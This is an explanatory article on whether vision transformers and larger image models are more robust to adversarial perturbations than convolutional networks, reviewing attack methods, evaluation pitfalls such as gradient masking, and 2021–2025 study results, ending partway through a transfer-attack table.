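# Are vision transformers and larger vision models inherently more robust to adversarial attack?

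## How adversarial robustness is defined and measured

An adversarial example is an image or other input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep classifying correctly despite such alterations. Deep image classifiers have shown very little of it since researchers began testing them around 2013, and for years almost all the classifiers tested were convolutional networks (CNNs). In 2020 a different design, the vision transformer (ViT), matched CNNs in accuracy, and in 2021 several groups reported that it was also harder to fool. Some also expected that larger models, trained on more images, would become harder to fool as they became more accurate.

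Both claims concern models that were not trained to resist adversarial attacks. Both also depend heavily on how robustness is measured, because the same network can appear robust under one attack and fail under another.

### The two architectures

The usual input in these experiments is a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the model receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A CNN slides small filters, often 3×3 pixels, over the picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, using the same weights at every position, so a pattern that moves produces the same response in a new place. The network has many layers of these filters, with a nonlinear function between layers. A unit in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, while a unit near the end depends on most of the picture. The last layer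 produces one score per class (the logits), and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. ResNet-50, a common CNN in these comparisons, has about 25 million parameters.

A vision transformer begins by cutting the picture up. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, split an image of height H and width W into square patches of P×P pixels, which gives HW/P² patches: 196 of them when the image is 224×224 and P is 16. A learned linear map turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector, the token, and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. One extra token, whose final state feeds the classifier, joins the sequence. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base model (ViT-B, 86 million parameters) and 24 in the large one (ViT-L, 307 million). Each layer first mixes the tokens by self-attention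 and then processes every token separately with a small network. For the mixing, the layer computes from each token i a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and gives the token a weighted average of all the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The weights aᵢⱼ come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one. A patch in one corner can use information from a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer, which a CNN's small filters do not allow. The weights also depend on the image, whereas a CNN applies the same filters to every image.

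Because of this freedom, transformers need more training data. When trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) without strong regularisation, the transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They matched or beat the best CNNs only after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images. So the ViTs available for download in 2021 often differed from ordinary ResNets in training data as well as architecture, and either could explain a difference in robustness. DeiT, a version trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation, removes the difference in training data but introduces a difference in training recipe.

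### The perturbation budget

For an image x that a model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is usually defined as any valid image within distance ε of x that the model puts in a different class (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The distance measure and the budget ε determine which changes count as small.

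Most comparisons between transformers and CNNs use the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker may change all 150,528 values at once, each by up to ε in either direction. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares of the changes), and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Under either of these, the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. An ℓ2 budget of 3, which Croce and Hein use for ImageNet, lets the attacker change nine values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 4/255 would exceed that budget, since it gives an ℓ2 distance of 6.1. The ℓ1 distance of the same change is about 2,361.

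Papers give ℓ∞ budgets either on a scale from 0 to 1 or in 255ths, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. Multiplying by 255 converts the first into the second. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that eight-bit storage discards anything finer than 1/255. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level, so saving the picture as an eight-bit file would round the perturbation away completely. An experiment at that budget shows how the model behaves on inputs very close to the original image, but the result does not apply to an attacker who has to submit an image file.

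*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) uses 4/255 as the standard budget on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, most defences in Croce and Hein's survey are claimed to be robust at 8/255. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) allows 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet, about four times the standard ImageNet budget.

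### Why tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that a change of a few grey levels can matter at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier, whose score for an image is s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. If the attacker adds ηᵢ to each input, with no ηᵢ larger than ε in size, the score changes by Σᵢ wᵢηᵢ. The best choice is to push every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. All the contributions then point the same way, and the score shifts by

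ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs. The budget per pixel stays fixed while the effect grows with n. With 150,528 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.001, the shifts come out as follows.

| ℓ∞ budget ε | Grey levels out of 255 | Largest shift in the linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.51 |
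| 4/255 | 4 | 2.36 |
| 0.031 | about 8 | 4.67 |
| 0.062 | about 16 | 9.33 |

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift at 4/255 is about 0.006, roughly 388 times smaller than the shift an attacker achieves. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with a large perturbation limit of 0.25.

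For a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of a linear model's weights. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attacker can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With an ℓ2 budget the factor is the gradient's Euclidean length, and with an ℓ1 budget it is the largest absolute entry. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more nonlinearity along the line from an image to its adversarial version than in random directions, which counts against the linear account as a full explanation for deep networks. The approximation should hold best at very small budgets. A network that looks more robust at ε = 0.001 may only have a flatter loss near the image, and that advantage may not persist at 4/255.

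### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the linear argument. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L once and moves every input value by the full budget ε: x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where y is the correct label. This is the worst possible perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, but only a guess for a deep network, because the gradient may change direction over the step.

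Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, clips every value back to within ε of the original. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and restart several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses lay close together. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

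An attack that takes many steps can be much stronger than one that takes a single step. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a large ResNet, pretrained on a big dataset, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10. The model classified 85.2% of the images correctly after FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.0% after PGD, which takes many.

PGD also has weaknesses, which Croce and Hein trace to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches one, and limited computer precision can round it to exactly zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow when the model is very confident. One CIFAR-10 model in their survey classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and appeared almost immune to an attack using cross-entropy, with 79.67% accuracy. An attack using a different loss reduced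 its accuracy to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, also made PGD effective again.

AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy starts with steps of 2ε and halves them whenever progress stalls, resuming from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the "difference of logits ratio" divides the gap between the correct class and its rival by another gap between logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
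- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class, again with nine target classes, instead of maximising a loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the image at random, keeps what helps, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and the image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. In 13 cases, the gap was more than ten percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for this kind of robustness.

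### What the attacker knows, and gradient masking

FGSM, PGD and the first three parts of AutoAttack are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must either query the model, as Square Attack does, or use a substitute model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. Mahmood and colleagues measure transferability from model i to model j by taking images that both models classify correctly, attacking them on i, and calculating the share that j then misclassifies.

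A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so black-box attacks should never come out stronger. When they do, the likely cause is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a single conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to unusable gradients. Some of these defences contained steps that one cannot differentiate, others added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradients vanished or exploded. Once the three researchers had replaced or averaged the bad gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and one in part. They also list warning signs:

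- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A larger budget brings no more success.
- An unlimited budget still leaves some images standing.

Croce and Hein tested one defence that used an activation function designed to make gradients useless. FAB, which follows gradients, left the model at its clean accuracy of 79.28%. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, cut accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. The defence's own paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

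Gradient masking can also arise by accident in models that, like an ordinary ViT or ResNet, were not designed to mislead an attacker. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of exactly zero in small CNNs trained on voting data, because the models had become so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded their probabilities to 0 and 1. According to *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), the gradient through self-attention can, under some conditions, behave almost as if the attention weights aᵢⱼ were constant. PGD then works mainly through the values vⱼ and largely misses the damage it could do by redirecting attention. If that is right, an attack tuned on CNNs may make transformers look more robust than they are.

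This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular model being tested. (Auto-PGD adapts its step size, but it is not adaptive in this sense.) In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the published defences they examined, although the designers of almost all of them had already tested them with attacks they considered adaptive. No single strategy worked on every defence, and the paper concludes that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a "minimal test" and do not claim that it replaces adaptive attacks.

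Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools a model, whereas a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Robust accuracy has the same limitation. A score of 0% is conclusive because the attacker has found a misclassified version of every test image. But a score of 40% shows only how well the model withstood the attacks that were tried, and a stronger attack might lower it.

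### Adversarial training

Standard training chooses the model's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues wrote down what one would minimise instead if robustness were the aim:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most. The trainer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low, which is the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the model on the perturbed images. This multiplies the computation needed for training because every PGD step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network.

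The strongest CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's survey were variations on Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' own model had 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained model had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy at 4/255. These numbers are modest, but they show how much accuracy a model can keep at standard perturbation budgets when it is trained for robustness. They are therefore the natural baseline for any claim that architecture or size provides robustness without such training.

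### Distribution shift is a different test

"Robust" can also describe a model that stays accurate under distribution shift, when the test images differ from the training images in ways not designed to fool the model. Bai and colleagues use three such tests alongside their attacks: ImageNet-C, which has 75 kinds of corruption; Stylized-ImageNet, which removes local texture but keeps overall shapes; and ImageNet-A, which contains difficult real photographs. Researchers call these photographs "natural adversarial examples", a confusing name because no attacker computed them.

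Accuracy on these sets is an average over images chosen in advance. Robust accuracy depends on the worst point in a region around each image, which an optimiser searches for separately for each model. Early claims that transformers are more robust drew on both kinds of measurement. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) based its claim on attacks, while another claim was based largely on corrupted and restyled images, and readers could easily mistake the two for confirmation of each other.

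In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise did little to protect networks against adversarial attack. They trained networks of the same type on handwritten digits and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.25. The error rate was 89.4% after standard training, 86.2% after training on images with random noise of the same size at every pixel, and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

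## The 2021 evidence that transformers resist small perturbations better

Shao and colleagues made the most detailed early case for transformers, first published in March 2021 and revised in 2022. For their main comparison, they attacked unmodified public ImageNet models with AutoAttack. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, ViT-S/16 (a small ViT with patches of 16×16 pixels) still classified 48.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 13.2% for ResNet50-32x4d (a ResNet-50 variant that splits its filters into 32 groups).

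An obvious suspicion is that ResNets are simply old. The 2022 revision therefore includes ConvNeXt-S, a CNN whose designers borrowed many choices from transformers, among them larger filters and an input layer that works on patches. It reached 15.9%, so the small ViT kept about three times as many images as a modern CNN. (The paper also reports PGD results, but its two PGD tables disagree about ConvNeXt-S, so the AutoAttack figures are the safer ones to compare.)

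AutoAttack is a fairly strong test. It could still overstate the ViT's robustness because nobody had tuned it for attention, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

### Other groups also found a gap

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, adding a third kind of model, MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches as a ViT does but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. They attacked ViTs, Mixers and ResNets with 20 steps of PGD on an ImageNet-compatible image set from a 2017 competition.

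Their paper gives attack success rates that count every misclassified image, including those the model got wrong before the attack. Subtracting those rates from 100 gives robust accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.1/255 | 0.3/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 90.7% | 77.4% | 36.4% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 85.6% | 70.8% | 31.7% | 12.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
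| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 18.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 93.0% | 64.2% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about a billion images | 96.3% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The 0.3/255 column is the best one to compare with Shao and colleagues' results, since 0.3/255 is about 0.0012. There, the pretrained ViT-B/16 leads the ImageNet-only ResNet-50 by 23 points, about two thirds of the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d in their test. The ViT still leads when trained only on ImageNet, and training on a billion extra images didn't make the ResNet more robust at that budget, so pretraining data can't be the main cause. Benz and colleagues repeated the attack at 0.3/255 on the ImageNet validation set and compared the models class by class. Each ViT and each Mixer was more robust than each CNN on more than 945 of the 1,000 classes.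 Robustness still varied widely between classes, with the attack succeeding against the larger ViT on every picture of a "screen" and no picture of a "yellow lady's slipper".

At the smallest budget, 0.1/255, the paper reports that some ViTs and Mixers scored lower than the CNNs. Most of this gap seems to come from differences in clean accuracy. Under attack, the ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone scored 55.1% and ResNet-50 scored 64.2%, but their clean accuracies were 79.2% and 93.0%. The ViT therefore kept 69.6% of its clean accuracy, and ResNet-50 kept 69.0%.

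The advantage appears much smaller under attacks that search for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack balances the length of the perturbation against a term that rewards misclassification, and a longer average perturbation indicates a more robust model. The average was 0.468 for the pretrained ViT-B/16, 0.408 for the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, and 0.371 for ResNet-50. The ViT-B/16 therefore required a perturbation only 10% longer than ResNet-50 did when both were trained on the same images. The larger ViT trained on ImageNet alone required a shorter perturbation (0.335) than ResNet-50.

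Attackers who could only query the model had far more trouble with ViTs. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping it misclassified. On 100 images, it ended at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.74 for ResNet-50, 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 7.41 for ViT-L/16. C&W, which uses the model's weights to compute gradients, fooled the same ViT-L/16 at an average distance of only 0.459. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were therefore about 16 times as large as C&W's on ViT-L/16, and about five times as large on ResNet-50. Much of ViT-L/16's apparent fourfold advantage over ResNet-50 comes from the difficulty of searching without gradients, which gives some protection against a real black-box attacker but none against one who has the model.

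Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Deforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also concluded that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, as did several other groups that year. These groups mostly attacked public models from the same small pool, which weakens their agreement as confirmation. If the ViTs were robust because of how they had been trained, every group would have measured that robustness and could have credited it to the architecture. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that, with public models, it is nearly impossible to rule out factors other than architecture.

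### Certified robustness

All of these figures are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower any of them. Shao and colleagues therefore also used randomised smoothing, a method that proves a lower bound. It replaces a classifier with a vote. The system adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no perturbation of ℓ2 length below

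R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, for example, a guarantee out to a radius of 0.5 requires Φ⁻¹(p) = 2, which means that 97.7% of noisy copies must land in the winning class. In practice, the share comes from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Shao and colleagues put a denoising network in front of each classifier instead of retraining it. The system built on ViT-S/16 was correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 on 39.7% of images, compared with 26.8% for the one built on ResNet50.

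An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is small, but it covers every perturbation that changes each of the 150,528 input values by up to 0.0013, slightly more than the 0.001 used in the AutoAttack comparison. No future attack within that radius can overturn the result. But the guarantee applies to the whole system of noise, denoiser and vote, not to ViT-S/16 used on its own. The score also depends heavily on how well the classifier handles denoised images, which tend to be blurry. A ViT that tolerates blur better than a ResNet would therefore earn larger certificates even if it were no more resistant to attack on its own. The certified result shows that ViTs work better in this kind of defence, but it is only indirect evidence about the undefended ViT.

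### The frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues use spatial frequency to explain why a transformer would be harder to fool. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky or the broad outline of a dog, and the high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Shao and colleagues argue that CNNs learn to rely on fine patterns that happen to go along with a class in the training set, while ViTs rely more on coarse patterns. An attacker can easily alter fine patterns, because a tiny change at every pixel adds up to a strong texture.

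They tested this with a filtered version of PGD. First they computed an ordinary PGD perturbation δ. Then they converted it into frequencies, deleted some, converted the rest back, and added the result to the image:

x′ = x + F⁻¹( M ⊙ F(δ) )

Here F is the frequency transform, and M is a mask with a 1 for every frequency to keep and a 0 for every frequency to delete. With a high-pass mask, which keeps only the perturbation's fine detail, and a budget of 0.01, ViT-B/16 classified 33.4% of images correctly and ResNet50-32x4d classified 3.3%. The high frequencies alone were enough to make the ResNet misclassify nearly every image, while much of the damage to the ViT had come from the lower frequencies that the mask deleted.

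The test shows that the models differ in which frequencies make PGD's perturbations effective. It doesn't show that the ViT is safer, because no attacker has a reason to remove the low frequencies. ViT-S/16 scored zero under AutoAttack at the same budget of 0.01.

Benz and colleagues filtered clean images and found that CNNs lost accuracy sooner than ViTs as fine detail was removed, while ViTs lost it fastest as coarse structure was removed. This fits the frequency account, but Mixer's results don't. Its accuracy followed the CNNs' trend under filtering, yet Mixer-B/16 matched the pretrained ViT-B/16 under PGD at 0.3/255. If reliance on high frequencies explained fragility at this perturbation size, Mixer should have been fragile too.

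Later work supports the claim that attacks on transformers and CNNs use different frequencies, but not the claim that this makes transformers more robust. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked models on CIFAR-10 and other sets of small images at 8/255. They then passed the adversarial images through a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse structure, and gradually let in more detail. With only the lowest frequencies present, CNNs did about as well on adversarial images as on clean ones, while transformers did 10 to 20 percentage points worse on the adversarial images than on the clean ones. As more detail was let in, the CNNs' accuracy on adversarial images rose to around 40%, then fell to 0%. The transformers' accuracy also fell to 0%.

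Blurring or compressing the input can blunt some attacks on CNNs by stripping out high frequencies. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that this kind of preprocessing didn't help plain ViTs, though it did help hybrids with convolutional parts. The reliance on low frequencies that protects a ViT from some attacks may also expose it to others. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) designed attacks that perturb chosen frequencies directly, and concluded that this reliance can make a transformer more vulnerable than a CNN to such attacks.

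Benz and colleagues suggest a different reason for the CNNs' weakness, which is that a CNN responds to a feature in any position, so an attacker can add up small responses from many places. They trained three small networks, each with just under five million parameters, to tell an image with a vertical black stripe in the centre from one with a horizontal stripe. The attack on the CNN covered the whole image with faint stripes of the opposite kind. The attack on the fully connected network, which has a separate weight for each position, produced a single stripe in the middle.

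The average C&W perturbation had a length of 12.55 for the CNN, 25.06 for the fully connected network and 27.82 for the ViT. The fully connected network uses neither convolution nor attention, yet it did nearly as well as the transformer. This suggests that the gap comes more from the CNN's shared filters than from the transformer's attention. The sample is two images, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

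### Attention or training recipe

Shao and colleagues' own AutoAttack results are evidence against attention as the cause of the robustness, though it is the natural candidate because it distinguishes transformers from other models. All the figures below are for a perturbation budget of 0.001.

| Model | How it combines distant parts of the image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, with sharpness-aware minimisation | Attention among all patches | 59.8% |
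| ViT-S/16 | Attention among all patches | 48.1% |
| The first row's ViT, without sharpness-aware minimisation | Attention among all patches | 39.8% |
| MLP-Mixer | Fixed weights among all patches | 34.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolution with large filters | 15.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolution with small filters | 13.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Attention, after merging neighbouring patches | 12.9% |
| Swin-S | Attention within local windows | 7.9% |

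The highest score, 59.8%, is the one that makes transformers look most impressive, and it owes 20 points to the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a way of training that looks for parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss:

min over θ of { max over ‖ν‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ν) }

At each update, the trainer computes a gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The formula matches that of adversarial training, except that the worst case is over changes ν to the weights rather than to the image. Training uses no adversarial examples. Even so, changing the optimiser raised one ViT's score from 39.8% to 59.8%, a 20-point gain, while the whole gap between the ordinary version of that ViT and ConvNeXt-S is 24 points. Because one part of the training recipe can change the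 score this much, a comparison of public models with different recipes can't show that the remaining gap is due to architecture.

MLP-Mixer beat both CNNs by a wide margin without using attention, while Swin-S and T2T-ViT-14, which do use it, did worse than ResNet50-32x4d. In tests by Benz and colleagues, Mixer-B/16 also beat the pretrained ViT-B/16, keeping 18.0% of images at 0.5/255 compared with 13.5%.

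What the more robust models in the table share is that they mix information among all patches from the first layer on. The four at the bottom all build in some preference for neighbouring pixels. Shao and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that adding convolutional or token-merging blocks to a ViT improves its accuracy at a cost in robustness, because these blocks help it to learn fine detail. This is a better hypothesis than attention. It rests on a handful of models, however, and they differ in much besides locality, including the data and augmentation that went into them. Shao and colleagues object to imposing one training recipe on different architectures, and there's something to the objection, but public models with a recipe each leave the two causes tangled together. (Size and data don't offer an easy way out either, since neither reliably helped in their tests.)

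### An advantage of less than one grey level

The budget matters as much as the cause. Shao and colleagues attacked ViT-S/16 with AutoAttack at four budgets:

| Budget ε | Grey levels out of 255 | ViT-S/16 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 48.1% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 6.0% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.0% |

The model lost nearly all its accuracy to perturbations that changed each pixel value by less than one level (1/255). The last budget in the table is only about two thirds of 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet.

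Benz and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 13.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.3/255, while the pretrained ViT-B/16's fell to 13.5% at 0.5/255. The attacker therefore needed a budget about 1.7 times as large to lower the ViT's accuracy to about the same level. That's a clear difference in sensitivity, but the extra amount is only a fifth of a grey level.

An ordinary image file can't store changes this small. Suppose the clean image is an eight-bit file at the model's input resolution, and one of its values is 120. With a budget of 0.001, the attacker can change this value by at most 0.255, and saving the image rounds it back to 120. The same happens to every other value, so the saved file is identical to the original and the model gives its original answer. This holds for any ℓ∞ budget below half a level, or 0.00196. At a budget of 0.003, a full-sized change rounds up to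 a whole level, which exceeds the budget.

The rounding affects anyone who has to submit a file, such as a picture uploaded to a content filter, but not someone who can write numbers straight into the model's input, for instance through software that has taken over an earlier processing step. If an attacker can submit a larger picture that the system then shrinks, the effect depends on whether the system rounds again after shrinking. When shrinking averages four stored values into one, raising one of them by a single level raises the average by a quarter of a level. That change reaches the model if the system keeps the fraction, but is lost if it rounds again.

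The argument doesn't carry over to ℓ2 attacks either, because these can concentrate their changes on fewer values. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change about 16,000 of the 150,528 values by one whole level each, and those changes survive saving. C&W's perturbations against ViT-B/16 have an average length of 0.468, which is close to that budget. So the ViT's small advantage under C&W could matter for real files. However, C&W doesn't restrict its changes to whole levels, and that restriction would probably make the perturbations somewhat longer.

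The smallest usable budget for an ℓ∞ attacker who submits files at the input resolution is one intensity level, 1/255 or about 0.0039. At that budget, the accuracy of Shao and colleagues' ViT-S/16 was somewhere between 0.5% and 6.0%. In Benz and colleagues' PGD results, the pretrained ViT-B/16 classified 2.5% of images correctly and ResNet-50 0.5%, so the ViT was still ahead, but both models were almost always wrong.

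PGD reduced both ViT-L/16 and ResNet-50 to zero, but testing only with the weaker, one-step FGSM would have suggested that the transformer had a large advantage at a realistic budget. Under FGSM at 3/255 in the same study, ViT-L/16 still classified 32.7% of images correctly, compared with 6.1% for ResNet-50.

Aldahdooh and colleagues began their ℓ∞ tests at 1/255, one full grey level, where the ranking of the models was less clear-cut than their conclusion suggests. Under PGD at that size, ResNets matched or beat several of the ViTs. At 4/255, every model they tested, of either kind, misclassified 98% to 100% of images. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) took it as established that ViTs without adversarial training are no more robust than CNNs under the usual attack settings.

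## Standard-strength attacks and transfer between architectures

A lead at perturbation budgets below one grey level may not hold at the sizes attackers normally use. In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues tested larger budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.062 on ImageNet. They compared ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNet-style CNNs pretrained on ImageNet-21K (about 14 million images). The ViTs had the same pretraining, so BiT is a fairer comparison for them than a ResNet trained on ImageNet alone.

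### Six white-box attacks

Each attack used 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly, so every model started at 100% accuracy. Four of the attacks were FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, a C&W attack and Auto-PGD. The fifth, the momentum iterative method (MIM), adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one, which helps keep the perturbation from getting stuck at small bumps in the loss. The sixth, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gets around gradient masking by substituting a smooth approximation for any step in the model that can't be differentiated.

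Robust accuracy on ImageNet came out as follows:

| Model | FGSM | BPDA | PGD, MIM, C&W and Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 23.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16, 224-pixel input | 27.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16, 512-pixel input | 29.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 28.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 60.9% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

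The last column gives one figure per model because each of the four attacks fooled every model on every image. On CIFAR-10, some of the ViTs still classified a few images correctly under PGD and MIM (5.9% for ViT-L-16 under MIM), but C&W and Auto-PGD fooled them on these images too.

Testing with FGSM alone would wrongly suggest that BiT-M-R152x4 is far more robust than the other models and that size improves robustness. Under FGSM, BiT-M-R152x4 kept 60.9% accuracy, and the larger model scored higher in all three families. PGD, with the same budget of about 16 grey levels but steps of only 0.8, reduced BiT-M-R152x4's accuracy to 0%.

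Mahmood and colleagues also plotted BiT-M-R152x4's predictions for one photograph as they moved away from it along the gradient and along a random direction. The model classified the image correctly everywhere in the plot. They found this unsurprising for such a complex model, but a plot along one fixed gradient, like FGSM, can miss adversarial examples that lie in other directions. FGSM results can also vary widely between datasets for the same architecture. BiT-M-R101x3 kept 85.2% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2% on CIFAR-100.

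BPDA adds little here because a ViT is differentiable throughout, as noted in the study's supplement. With no non-differentiable component to replace, BPDA acts as one more iterative attack, apparently a poorly tuned one. The better evidence against gradient masking is that attacks using ordinary gradients reduced accuracy to 0%.

A table full of zeros doesn't show which model is more robust, and a ViT might still need a slightly larger perturbation than a CNN before it fails, as the tests at very small budgets suggest. But without adversarial training, none of these models has any useful robustness at 0.062, and Aldahdooh and colleagues' results suggest that any advantage at the usual 4/255 is small at most.

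### Transfer between model families

The finding that lasted concerns attackers who don't have the target's weights. Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between every pair of models on 1,000 images, trying FGSM, PGD and MIM and keeping the highest rate. These are some of the ImageNet results, with the model that supplied the gradients on the left:

| Perturbation made on | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 (512) | BiT-M-R50x1 | BiT-M-R152x4 | ResNet-50 |
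|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 39.6% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% |
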